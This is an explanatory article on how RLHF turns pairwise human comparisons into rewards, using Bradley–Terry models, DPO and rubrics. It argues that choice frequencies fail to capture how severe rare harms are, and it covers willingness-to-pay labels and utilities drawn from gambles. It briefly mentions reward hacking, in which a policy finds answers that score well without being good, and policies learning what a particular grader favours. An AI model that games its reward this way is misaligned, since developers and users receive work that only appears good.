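# Learning human preferences over risky AI outcomes from pairwise comparisons

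## How pairwise judgments become a reward that an AI system maximises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a clear summary or a considerate answer to a medical question. The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without stating how much better it is. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single numerical score. Finally, they train the AI system to give answers that score highly.

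Most comparisons concern ordinary quality, such as which answer is clearer, more accurate or more polite. But the same scores also guide the system when an answer carries a small chance of serious harm, and in those cases it matters a good deal what information the scores contain.

### The training pipeline

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the canonical case; ChatGPT followed nearly the same method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a range of prompts (users' questions or instructions). The team trained GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking is an efficient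 way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. The team fitted the reward model to these pairs. Finally, the language model, called the policy at this stage, answered prompts from a set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In symbols, the last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

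$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer drawn from the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is its score, so the first term is the average score. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from that model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training would push the policy towards odd answers unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are least trustworthy.

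Pairwise judgments are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on four fifths of the contractors predicted about 70% of the remaining contractors' choices, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who made the choice, so it combines all raters' preferences into one score. This becomes a problem when raters disagree about which harms matter most.

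### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a gap of 1 to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%.

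Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choices, and the zero point is a convention. InstructGPT's developers set it so that the answers their contractors had written scored zero on average. A negative score therefore does not mean that an answer does harm. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, one can even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the predicted choices, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a bad answer about medication is worse than a bad answer about cookery. A reward model will give each a score, but the gap between the two scores comes from how the network happens to generalise.

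To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small when the model gave the actual winner a high probability and large when the result was a surprise. Minimising the total is the same as choosing the scores under which the observed choices were most probable.

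Suppose raters compare answers A, B and C, 100 times for each pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and A beats C 80 times. Each of the first two results, taken alone, implies a score gap of $\ln(70/30)\approx 0.85$. If both gaps held, A would score 1.69 higher than C and win about 84 of their 100 comparisons. A won only 80, so no three scores reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

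The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a rule for finding the compromise. Each comparison has a residual, which is the observed result minus the predicted probability. An option needs a higher score if it wins more often than predicted and a lower score if it wins less often. The fit is finished when each option's residuals add up to zero, which means that its predicted wins equal its actual wins.

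A won 150 of its 200 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 50. The numbers are symmetrical around B, so put B at 0, A at $s$ and C at $-s$. The rule then requires

$$100\,\sigma(s)+100\,\sigma(2s)=150.$$

Setting $s=0.80$ gives 152.2 predicted wins for A, which is too many, and $s=0.75$ gives 149.7, which is slightly too few. The predicted and observed wins match at $s=0.756$.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted score gap | Predicted win rate |
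|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.76 | 68.1% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.76 | 68.1% |
| A over C | 80% | 1.51 | 81.9% |

A does about two points better against B than the fitted scores predict and about two points worse against C, so the errors cancel. A reward model is fitted the same way, but with a neural network in place of the three free numbers, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. The 0.76 difference between A and B reflects how often people pick A, and whether it also measures how strongly they prefer A is a separate question.

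### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgment, which uses people's judgments of pairs to measure things that can't be measured directly, such as the perceived heaviness of objects or the severity of an attitude. Ernst Zermelo worked out what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula in the 1920s to score tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula on a different scale.

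*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought learning from pairwise comparisons into modern reinforcement learning. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds to choose. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. With about an hour of human time, the team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a good formula. Their choice model assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is much better than the other. The model therefore never predicts more than a 95% chance that a rater will choose the higher-scoring clip, however large the gap in scores.

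### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the reward model as a separate network but keeps the choice model. It starts from a known solution to the training objective above. The ideal policy takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For any two answers to the same prompt this means

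$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

The formula is useful beyond DPO because it shows how training magnifies a preference. A and B from the worked example have a gap of 0.76. If the original model was equally likely to give either, the trained policy favours A by about 2 to 1 with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$ it favours A by roughly 1,900 to 1, so a preference that about two in three raters share becomes close to a fixed rule.

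Rafailov and colleagues invert this relation in direct preference optimisation (DPO). If scores determine the ideal policy, then a policy implies scores, which equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. A developer can put these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on the longer procedure in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The two methods differ little for questions about risk. Both treat a choice as a noisy measurement of the difference between two scores, and DPO cannot determine anything that pairwise choices leave undetermined.

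### Comparisons beside principles, rubrics and AI judges

In 2023, RLHF was nearly all that developers did after a model's initial training on text. Lambert describes it as one of several components in the September 2026 edition of his book. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and they use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether mathematics or code is right. They still use comparisons for qualities that no program can check. It is hard to say how much the leading commercial models depend on comparisons, because the companies do not publish their full training methods.

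An AI model now often makes the comparisons instead of a person. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI model's judgment. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large documented use of such judgments. People write a list of principles, and an AI model decides which of two answers fits a principle better. The rest of the pipeline, including the choice model, is unchanged. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human comparisons as noisy with little bias, and AI comparisons as consistent but biased in ways that spread through the trained system. He expects human data to stay in use.

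Rubrics are a bigger departure because they can produce a reward without comparing answers. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and an AI judge scores each answer against it. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that gives desirable features weights from 1 to 5 and common mistakes weights of −1 or −2. A person, or more often a language model, specifies how much a mistake counts against a merit, whereas a Bradley–Terry model has to infer such magnitudes from choices. Explicit weights can be inspected, but they may still be wrong.

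This approach is often tested on health questions. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics. Training with its refined rubrics led to higher scores on 500 held-out prompts than training with a rival set. However, the same AI model graded answers during training and in the final test, so part of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores highly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) supports this concern. It compared five AI judges on medical and scientific questions and found that changing the judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained policy.

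Rubric-based methods still depend on pairwise comparisons, but use them to develop the rubrics. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that the plain Bradley–Terry score is opaque and invites reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. Yet its own rubric method starts from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also trains its rubric writer and judge on ordinary preference pairs, rewarding them when the preferred answer comes out ahead. According to the overview in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), aligning language models with what people want still typically relies on a Bradley–Terry-style reward model.

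### Answers, outcomes and gambles

All of these methods score an answer, which is a piece of text. An outcome is what happens afterwards, such as the user recovering, losing a day at the clinic, or taking the wrong dose. The same answer can lead to different outcomes for different users, so its outcome is uncertain. An option that leads to several possible outcomes with stated probabilities is called a gamble, or lottery. In terms of risk, most answers to serious questions are also gambles, but with unstated probabilities.

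Christiano's raters saw more of the outcome than today's raters of language models do. If the simulated robot fell over, they could see it happen in the clip. In the standard set-up for language models, as Lambert notes, the entire episode is one prompt and one answer, and training uses nothing that happens in the world after the answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI first asked contractors to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Contractors instead marked features they could see on the page, such as violent content or language unsuitable for a customer assistant. OpenAI also had them prioritise helpfulness when comparing answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Both choices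 are understandable, but the reward model learned from the training comparisons, which contained little information about what might follow from an answer.

Suppose a user asks a health assistant whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a prescription drug. The assistant can give a cautious answer, advising the user to ask a pharmacist, or a direct one, naming a dose. The cautious answer always has value 1. The direct answer has value 3, because it saves time and relieves pain sooner, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it instead leads to an injury of size $H$, which has value $-H$. The units are arbitrary, so only the size of the injury relative to the everyday benefit matters.

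The usual benchmark for such a choice is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the direct answer that gives

$$0.999\times 3-0.001\times H=2.997-0.001H.$$

The direct answer is worth more than the cautious answer, which has a value of 1, only if $H$ is below 1,997. With an injury of size 500, the direct answer is worth about 2.5, so it is clearly better. With an injury of size 10,000, it is worth about −7, and an assistant that routinely gives it does more harm than good, even though 999 in 1,000 users are better off.

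The expectation in the training objective does not account for such cases, because it is taken over prompts and the policy's answers, not over what happens to the user. Each answer gets one score, so the policy will favour the right answer here only if the direct answer's score already reflects the 1 in 1,000 chance and the size of $H$. The raters would have to account for both when they compare the answers. A rater who pictures the usual course of events compares 3 with 1 and picks the direct answer, whether $H$ is 100 or 100,000. A more careful rater has to estimate the probability and size of the injury and choose a way to combine them, but the reward model receives only the resulting choice.

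## What the learned score measures: how often people prefer something, or how much

The health assistant should give the direct answer if the possible injury has size 500, and the cautious one if it has size 10,000. In both cases, people would rank the three outcomes the same way, with quick relief first, the cautious answer's modest benefit second and the injury last. This ranking is ordinal information. The right answer depends on cardinal information, which also includes how the differences between outcomes compare in size. The injury is 250 times as far below the cautious outcome as quick relief is above it in the first case, and 5,000 times as far in the second.

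*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an AI system chooses between a consistently mediocre action and one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The system should choose the mediocre action if people only slightly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, but the risk may be worth taking if they strongly prefer it.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, not capture how strongly people prefer one to another, so any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order would do. This is right for a system that writes several answers to a prompt and delivers the one with the highest score, but not when scores are averaged. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 2 and 3. An even chance of 0 or 3 is worth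 1.5 on average, less than a certain 2. Squaring the values keeps their order, but the gamble is now worth 4.5 and the certain outcome 4. Adding a constant to all three values, or multiplying them by the same positive number, would never reverse the choice. The usual training objective is an average over prompts, so magnitudes matter there even when no outcome is uncertain.

### A score gap is a log-odds

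Because a Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds of being chosen, it measures how consistently people choose.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses two pairs of answers to show that how often people prefer one answer can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better answer in both pairs.

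Suppose everyone recognises the better text in each pair, but raters click the wrong button in 1% of comparisons. The better text then wins 99 comparisons in 100, and both score gaps are $\ln 99\approx 4.6$. The gaps change with the rate of wrong clicks, to 2.9 at 5% and 6.9 at 0.1%, although the medical advice is equally dangerous in each case.

A developer can include rater errors in the model, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps mistakes from shrinking the estimated gap between scores, but it cannot recover the gap's size once the choices no longer reflect it. If raters mislabel 1% of comparisons, a true score gap of 10 produces a win rate of 98.996%, and a gap of 20 produces one of 99.000%. Distinguishing these gaps would take about 20 million comparisons of the same pair, even if the developer knew the error rate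 exactly and accepted a difference of only two standard errors.

The problem gets worse when raters make no errors. If all 100 raters pick the same text, every increase in the gap makes the observed choices slightly more probable, so no finite gap fits best. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) recounts that, in direct preference optimisation, the ideal policy then never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty for moving away from the original model. Real training ends with a finite gap, whose size depends partly on when the developer stops. As the gap grows, each further increase raises the probability of the observed choices by less, which also limits how strongly a score can steer a policy away from a disaster.

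The zero point doesn't help, because it is only a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common choice is to make the scores sum to zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that such relative scores provide no reliable threshold for accepting an answer. Its method adds labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to place its ratings in the matching range. Raters could use these labels to separate dangerous advice from a typo, but the labels are still ordinal, so two answers labeled bad can differ enormously in how much harm they do.

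### When frequency does carry strength

In the middle of the range, there is a serious argument that how often a person prefers an option indicates how strongly she prefers it. Her choices vary when two options are nearly equal to her and become more consistent as the difference grows. Suppose she picks A over B 70% of the time and C over D 90% of the time. The score gaps are 0.85 and 2.2, so her second preference appears to be 2.6 times as strong as the first.

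The inference requires her to be equally noisy in both comparisons. To make that explicit, write her chance of picking A as

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(k\,(v_A-v_B)\big),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values of the options to her and $k$ is the noise scale. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the two extremes. At $k=0$ the choice is a coin toss, and as $k$ grows without limit the better option always wins. The fitted score gap is the product $k(v_A-v_B)$, and choices alone cannot separate its two factors. A gap of 0.4 could come from a value difference of 0.4 that raters see clearly, or from a difference of 40 that they hardly notice.

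*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. An example of the second kind is a comparison between a correct medical answer and a fluent one with a subtle error. Raters who miss the error choose each answer nearly equally often, so a Bradley–Terry model treats the two as nearly equal in value.

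People also differ in how noisy their judgments are. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the true differences were known. The fitted noise scale ran from 0.45 for the least consistent person to 2.70 for the most consistent. For a one-step difference, the least consistent person would be right 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%. Judging answers is a different task, but given a sixfold spread even in judging bars, it would be surprising if every rater of medical advice had the same noise scale.

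A 70% win rate can also arise without any rater wavering. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each rater is perfectly consistent but that raters differ in how they judge the answers. Under that assumption, 70% is the share of people who prefer A, whether strongly or weakly. They note that the same formula follows if the answers have fixed values and the randomness lies in the comparison itself.

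Ranking outcomes by how often a rater prefers them can even give the wrong order. A rater whose feelings fluctuate might prefer X by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and Y by 10 units on the other 40%. She would pick X more often, although Y is better by 3.4 units on average. The Bradley–Terry model excludes such cases by assuming that fluctuations are symmetrical.

*Time will tell* (2018) replaces that assumption with evidence from response times. People choose faster when their preference is strong, so a rater who occasionally prefers Y strongly should sometimes choose Y very quickly. If her choices of Y are slow, that pattern is unlikely, and the option she chooses most often is a safer guide.

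Response times may also help measure the strength of a preference. In the experiment with the bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for a tie to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. Xing calculates that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still small but several hundred times more than the choice carried. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a joint model of choices and times that reduces to Bradley–Terry if the times are ignored.

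Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. They compare times only within a group, such as one rater's answers, so that a slow reader isn't mistaken for someone with weak preferences. In simulations where response times differed between groups, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. But the simulations assumed that faster choices reflect larger differences in value. In the two pairs above, the relation could be reversed, because a rater can spot a typo in a second but may need several minutes and a reference book to find a dangerous dose.

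### The choice of curve

The size of a gap also depends on the curve that converts gaps into probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, and Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Sun and colleagues show that the two models differ in the assumed shape of the raters' errors. They say the logistic curve is preferred because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient.

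The table shows the gap implied by different levels of agreement. The two curves use different units, so each column is scaled to make the gap at 90% agreement equal 1.

| Share picking the better option | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| 99.9% | 3.14 | 2.41 |
| 99.99% | 4.19 | 2.90 |

The columns hardly differ up to 90%, so ordinary comparisons offer little evidence about which curve is right. At 99.9% the columns differ by almost a third, which can change a decision. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a good outcome to a mediocre one, and 99.9% prefer the mediocre outcome to a bad one. Under the logistic curve, the bad outcome is 3.14 times as far below the mediocre one as the good outcome is above it, so a gamble between good and bad beats the mediocre outcome only if the chance of the bad one is below 24%. Under the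 normal curve, the limit is 29%. The recommendation for a gamble with a 27% chance of the bad outcome therefore depends on the choice of curve, a convention the developer probably never thought about.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the curve from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that a curve fixed in advance may be wrong, and that picking the best of several ready-made curves need not help if none of them is right. It proposes fitting the scores and the curve together, requiring only that the curve never falls as the gap between two scores grows. The comparisons constrain the curve because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But near-unanimous pairs provide little usable information. A pair with 99.9% agreement produces on average one dissenting choice in 1,000 comparisons, and a few wrong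 clicks would outnumber it.

### When no set of scores fits

All these curves assume that one score per answer can account for the choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the condition for this to be true in the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer must have a single positive strength, and the odds of one answer beating another must equal the ratio of their strengths.

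They also describe a way of producing data that always meets the condition, which is to draw each prompt's winning answer from one distribution and its losing answer independently from another. Suppose A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the winners, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers. A is three times as common among winners as among losers, B is equally common in both, and C is one fifth as common among winners as among losers. These ratios are the strengths. A beats B by odds of 3 to 1, B beats C by 5 to 1, and A beats C by 15 to 1, which is the product of the other two. Each Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the answer's ratio, so in this case the score comes from counting how often an answer appears among the winners and the losers.

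Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever the choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent distributions would generate them. They conclude that developers should be wary of data in which someone made the better answer by editing the worse one, for example by correcting a typo, since the winner then depends on the loser.

Multiplying the odds in this way gives a test for any three answers. The earlier example, with win rates of 70%, 70% and 80%, fails it. In Xing's general version of the test, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

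Developers fit the model whether or not the data pass. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the result is the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the pairs that raters compared. A pair therefore counts for more if raters compared it more often. With the same win rates of 70%, 70% and 80%, if raters compared A with C 1,000 times instead of 100, the fitted gap between A and B would drop from 0.76 to 0.70, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

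Collecting more comparisons does not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two kinds of choices, one that fit the model and one that did not, with the same best-fitting scores. In both cases, the learned scores moved closer to the best-fitting scores as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. With the largest dataset, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points for choices that did not fit the model, compared with 2.8 points for those that did.

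Xing constructs a case in which the best-fitting scores reverse the true order of the top two options. A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Raters easily see the difference between B and C, but find A's advantages hard to detect, perhaps because they depend on a drug interaction that few people check. In one example, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but if raters compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons in total and B wins 128. The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a policy trained on them would favour B.

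It is less clear how often real data depart from the model by enough to matter. Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 AI models. The part that no set of scores can explain made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with only sampling noise ($p=0.008$). Counting ties as half a win weakened the result to $p=0.06$. Even if the departure is real, it worsens the predictions of the best-fitting scores by only about 0.0034 bits per comparison, so one score per AI model summarises these votes very well. But scores that fit frequencies almost perfectly can still be poor measures of strength of preference.

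### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum formalize the typo problem as a theorem about a developer who wants the best overall AI model but has only ordinal data. The theorem has four premises.

1. The developer has preferences over whole AI models, and these satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. She can rank any two models, and her ranking is transitive. It is also continuous, meaning that if she ranks three models, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, it is independent: mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportions, does not change which she prefers. Together the axioms imply that a model's worth is the sum, over prompts, of the average value of its answers.
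2. The data consist of any number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Each label correctly records which answer the developer prefers.
3. Training can reach only some models, namely those that the network can represent and that lie close enough to the original model.
4. A training algorithm succeeds only if it finds the best reachable model whatever the developer's preferences are and whichever models are reachable.

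The theorem states that no algorithm succeeds, and the proof needs only two prompts. Suppose training can reach two models. The first gives safe medical advice but leaves a typo in its answer to the other prompt, while the second corrects the typo but gives dangerous medical advice. A developer who values the medical correction at 100 and the typo correction at 0.2 should choose the first model. A developer who values the medical correction at 0.2 and the typo correction at 100 should choose the second. Both developers prefer safe advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to incorrect spelling, so they give the same labels. An algorithm that receives identical data picks the same model for both developers, so it picks the wrong model for one of them.

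The proof is sound, but its practical importance depends on its premises. If training could reach a model that corrects both mistakes, the ordinal labels would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. They take this as evidence that training improves the model on some prompts at the expense of others. The result is suggestive, but some comparisons would probably get worse through ordinary failures to generalise, even without a forced tradeoff. The fourth premise is also strong, because a developer who can rule out absurd preferences in advance may do well with ordinal data. The theorem does not quantify how much she would lose.

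The premise that labels are always correct is the most open to challenge. If raters sometimes waver, the two developers' values produce different data. If the first developer chose noisily, she would pick the safe advice almost always and the correct spelling only somewhat more than half the time, and these frequencies would show that she prefers the safe advice more strongly. Bradley–Terry training relies on this kind of information.

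Whitfill and Slocum answer that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so nobody observes how often people prefer one to the other. Sun and colleagues also report that comparisons are scarce, typically half as many as there are answers. But they prove that a neural network can still learn accurate choice probabilities by pooling information from similar answers, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently regular reward. So the lack of repetition is a practical problem that more data could ease.

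Unequal noise is a harder problem. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank models the same way only if one can be turned into the other by adding a constant for each prompt and multiplying all rewards by a single positive number. Comparisons don't determine the constants, but the constants don't affect the ranking. A noise scale that varies from prompt to prompt can change the ranking, because it multiplies some prompts' rewards by more than others'. If raters notice typos more reliably than medical errors, Bradley–Terry scores will give typos too much weight, and collecting more comparisons will only make the estimates of those wrong weights more precise.

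### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their own solution is to ask for the size of the preference directly. A rater picks the better answer and then states her willingness to pay, which is the most she would spend to get that answer instead of the other one. If $w$ is the stated payment for moving from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

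The gap between the two scores then has to match a stated amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if there are payments for every pair and the value of money is constant, maximising the average of these scores does find the best reachable model.

Five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers, stated payments for over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. Some of the data use a reference improvement worth 1 instead of dollars. Stating a payment reportedly added a modest 6% to 10% or so to the time per comparison. Each training comparison had one rater, and in a small separate test the raters' judgments matched about 67% of the time.

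On comparisons held out from training, scores trained on payments predicted the stated payments with a squared error 55.92% lower than scores trained on ordinal labels. So the payments contain a pattern that carries over to new comparisons and that training on ordinal labels misses. But the test favours the payment-trained scores, because they were trained on the same quantity that it measured.

A second argument against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum observe that the payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and conclude that the model's assumption fails. But the model's logistic curve describes how noisy a choice is for a given gap, not how many large and small gaps a dataset contains.

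Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments to find out whether payments lead to better models. In the first, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could feasibly say which model they preferred overall. Training could only choose how to mix the two models. Training on payments put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary direct preference optimisation, which uses only ordinal labels. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the right model 92% of the time and training on ordinal labels 33%. This is the most direct test of the theorem's practical importance, and the difference is statistically significant. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

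The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. The model's scores gave the exact size of every preference, so the experiment tested what perfect cardinal labels would achieve. Payment-style training reached a 50% higher average reward than ordinal training, which used only the direction of each preference. It also did better after 2,000 steps than ordinal training did after 14,000.

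For the third, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real payments.

| Measure | Ordinal labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer favoured | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
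| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods are correct about equally often, but training on payments does better on the comparisons that the AI judge or people consider important and worse on matters of style. The theorem describes this tradeoff. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The advantage on the payment-weighted measure ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points when Whitfill and Slocum varied the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and they report no significance tests for these results.

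### What a stated payment measures

The raters stated what they would pay but never paid it. To support using these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis from environmental economics as evidence that real and hypothetical payments tend not to differ greatly. It is unclear whether this holds for chatbot answers. A healthy rater who reads about a drug she doesn't take states what she would pay for an answer she doesn't need, and the person whom a wrong dose would hurt has no influence on that amount.

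Wealth is a second problem, because a payment depends on what a person can afford as well as how much she cares about the outcome. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, so a rater who names amounts twice as large as another rater's does not count twice as much. But if she named larger amounts because she cared more, the division removes that difference too.

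It also doesn't address the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same. Suppose a rater has $1,000 and values money logarithmically, so that losing half her money hurts equally however much she has. For improvements worth 0.1, 1 and 10 on her scale, she would pay at most $95, $632 and $999.95. The largest improvement is worth 100 times as much to her as the smallest, yet she would pay only 10.5 times as much for it. Her payments level off near her total wealth, much as choice frequencies level off near 100%, so the largest harms are again compressed. The distortion is small for modest improvements, such as a clearer explanation or a complete list, and most of the 25,000 comparisons probably involve improvements like these. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as another source of cardinal ratings, which could express the size of a harm in probabilities instead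 of dollars.

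## Using choices between gambles to measure how bad a harm is

Suppose a rater would spend a day at a clinic to avoid a 1 in 500 chance of a lasting injury, but not to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, these two pairwise comparisons show that she considers the injury between 500 and 1,000 times as bad as the lost day, though she never states a ratio herself. The ratio comes from the probabilities, so it does not depend on how often she wavers, or on her wealth, as her willingness to pay would.

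### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when such an inference is valid. Their theorem covers anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy the four axioms that Whitfill and Slocum assume for their developer: completeness (she can rank any two gambles), transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any percentage above zero.

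For such a person, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Her choices fix these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing the utilities in any other way, such as stretching only the worst ones, would give wrong predictions for some of her choices.

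The proof constructs the utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good to her as some gamble with probability $p$ of the best outcome and $1-p$ of the worst, and the outcome's utility is set to $p$. By independence, replacing any outcome inside a larger gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble leaves the larger gamble just as good to her. Every gamble therefore reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, and she prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance.

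In the health assistant example, quick relief is the best outcome, with utility 1, and the injury is the worst, with utility 0. If a rater is indifferent between the cautious answer and a direct answer that has a 1 in 400 chance of injury and otherwise brings quick relief, the cautious answer has utility 0.9975.

### The standard gamble

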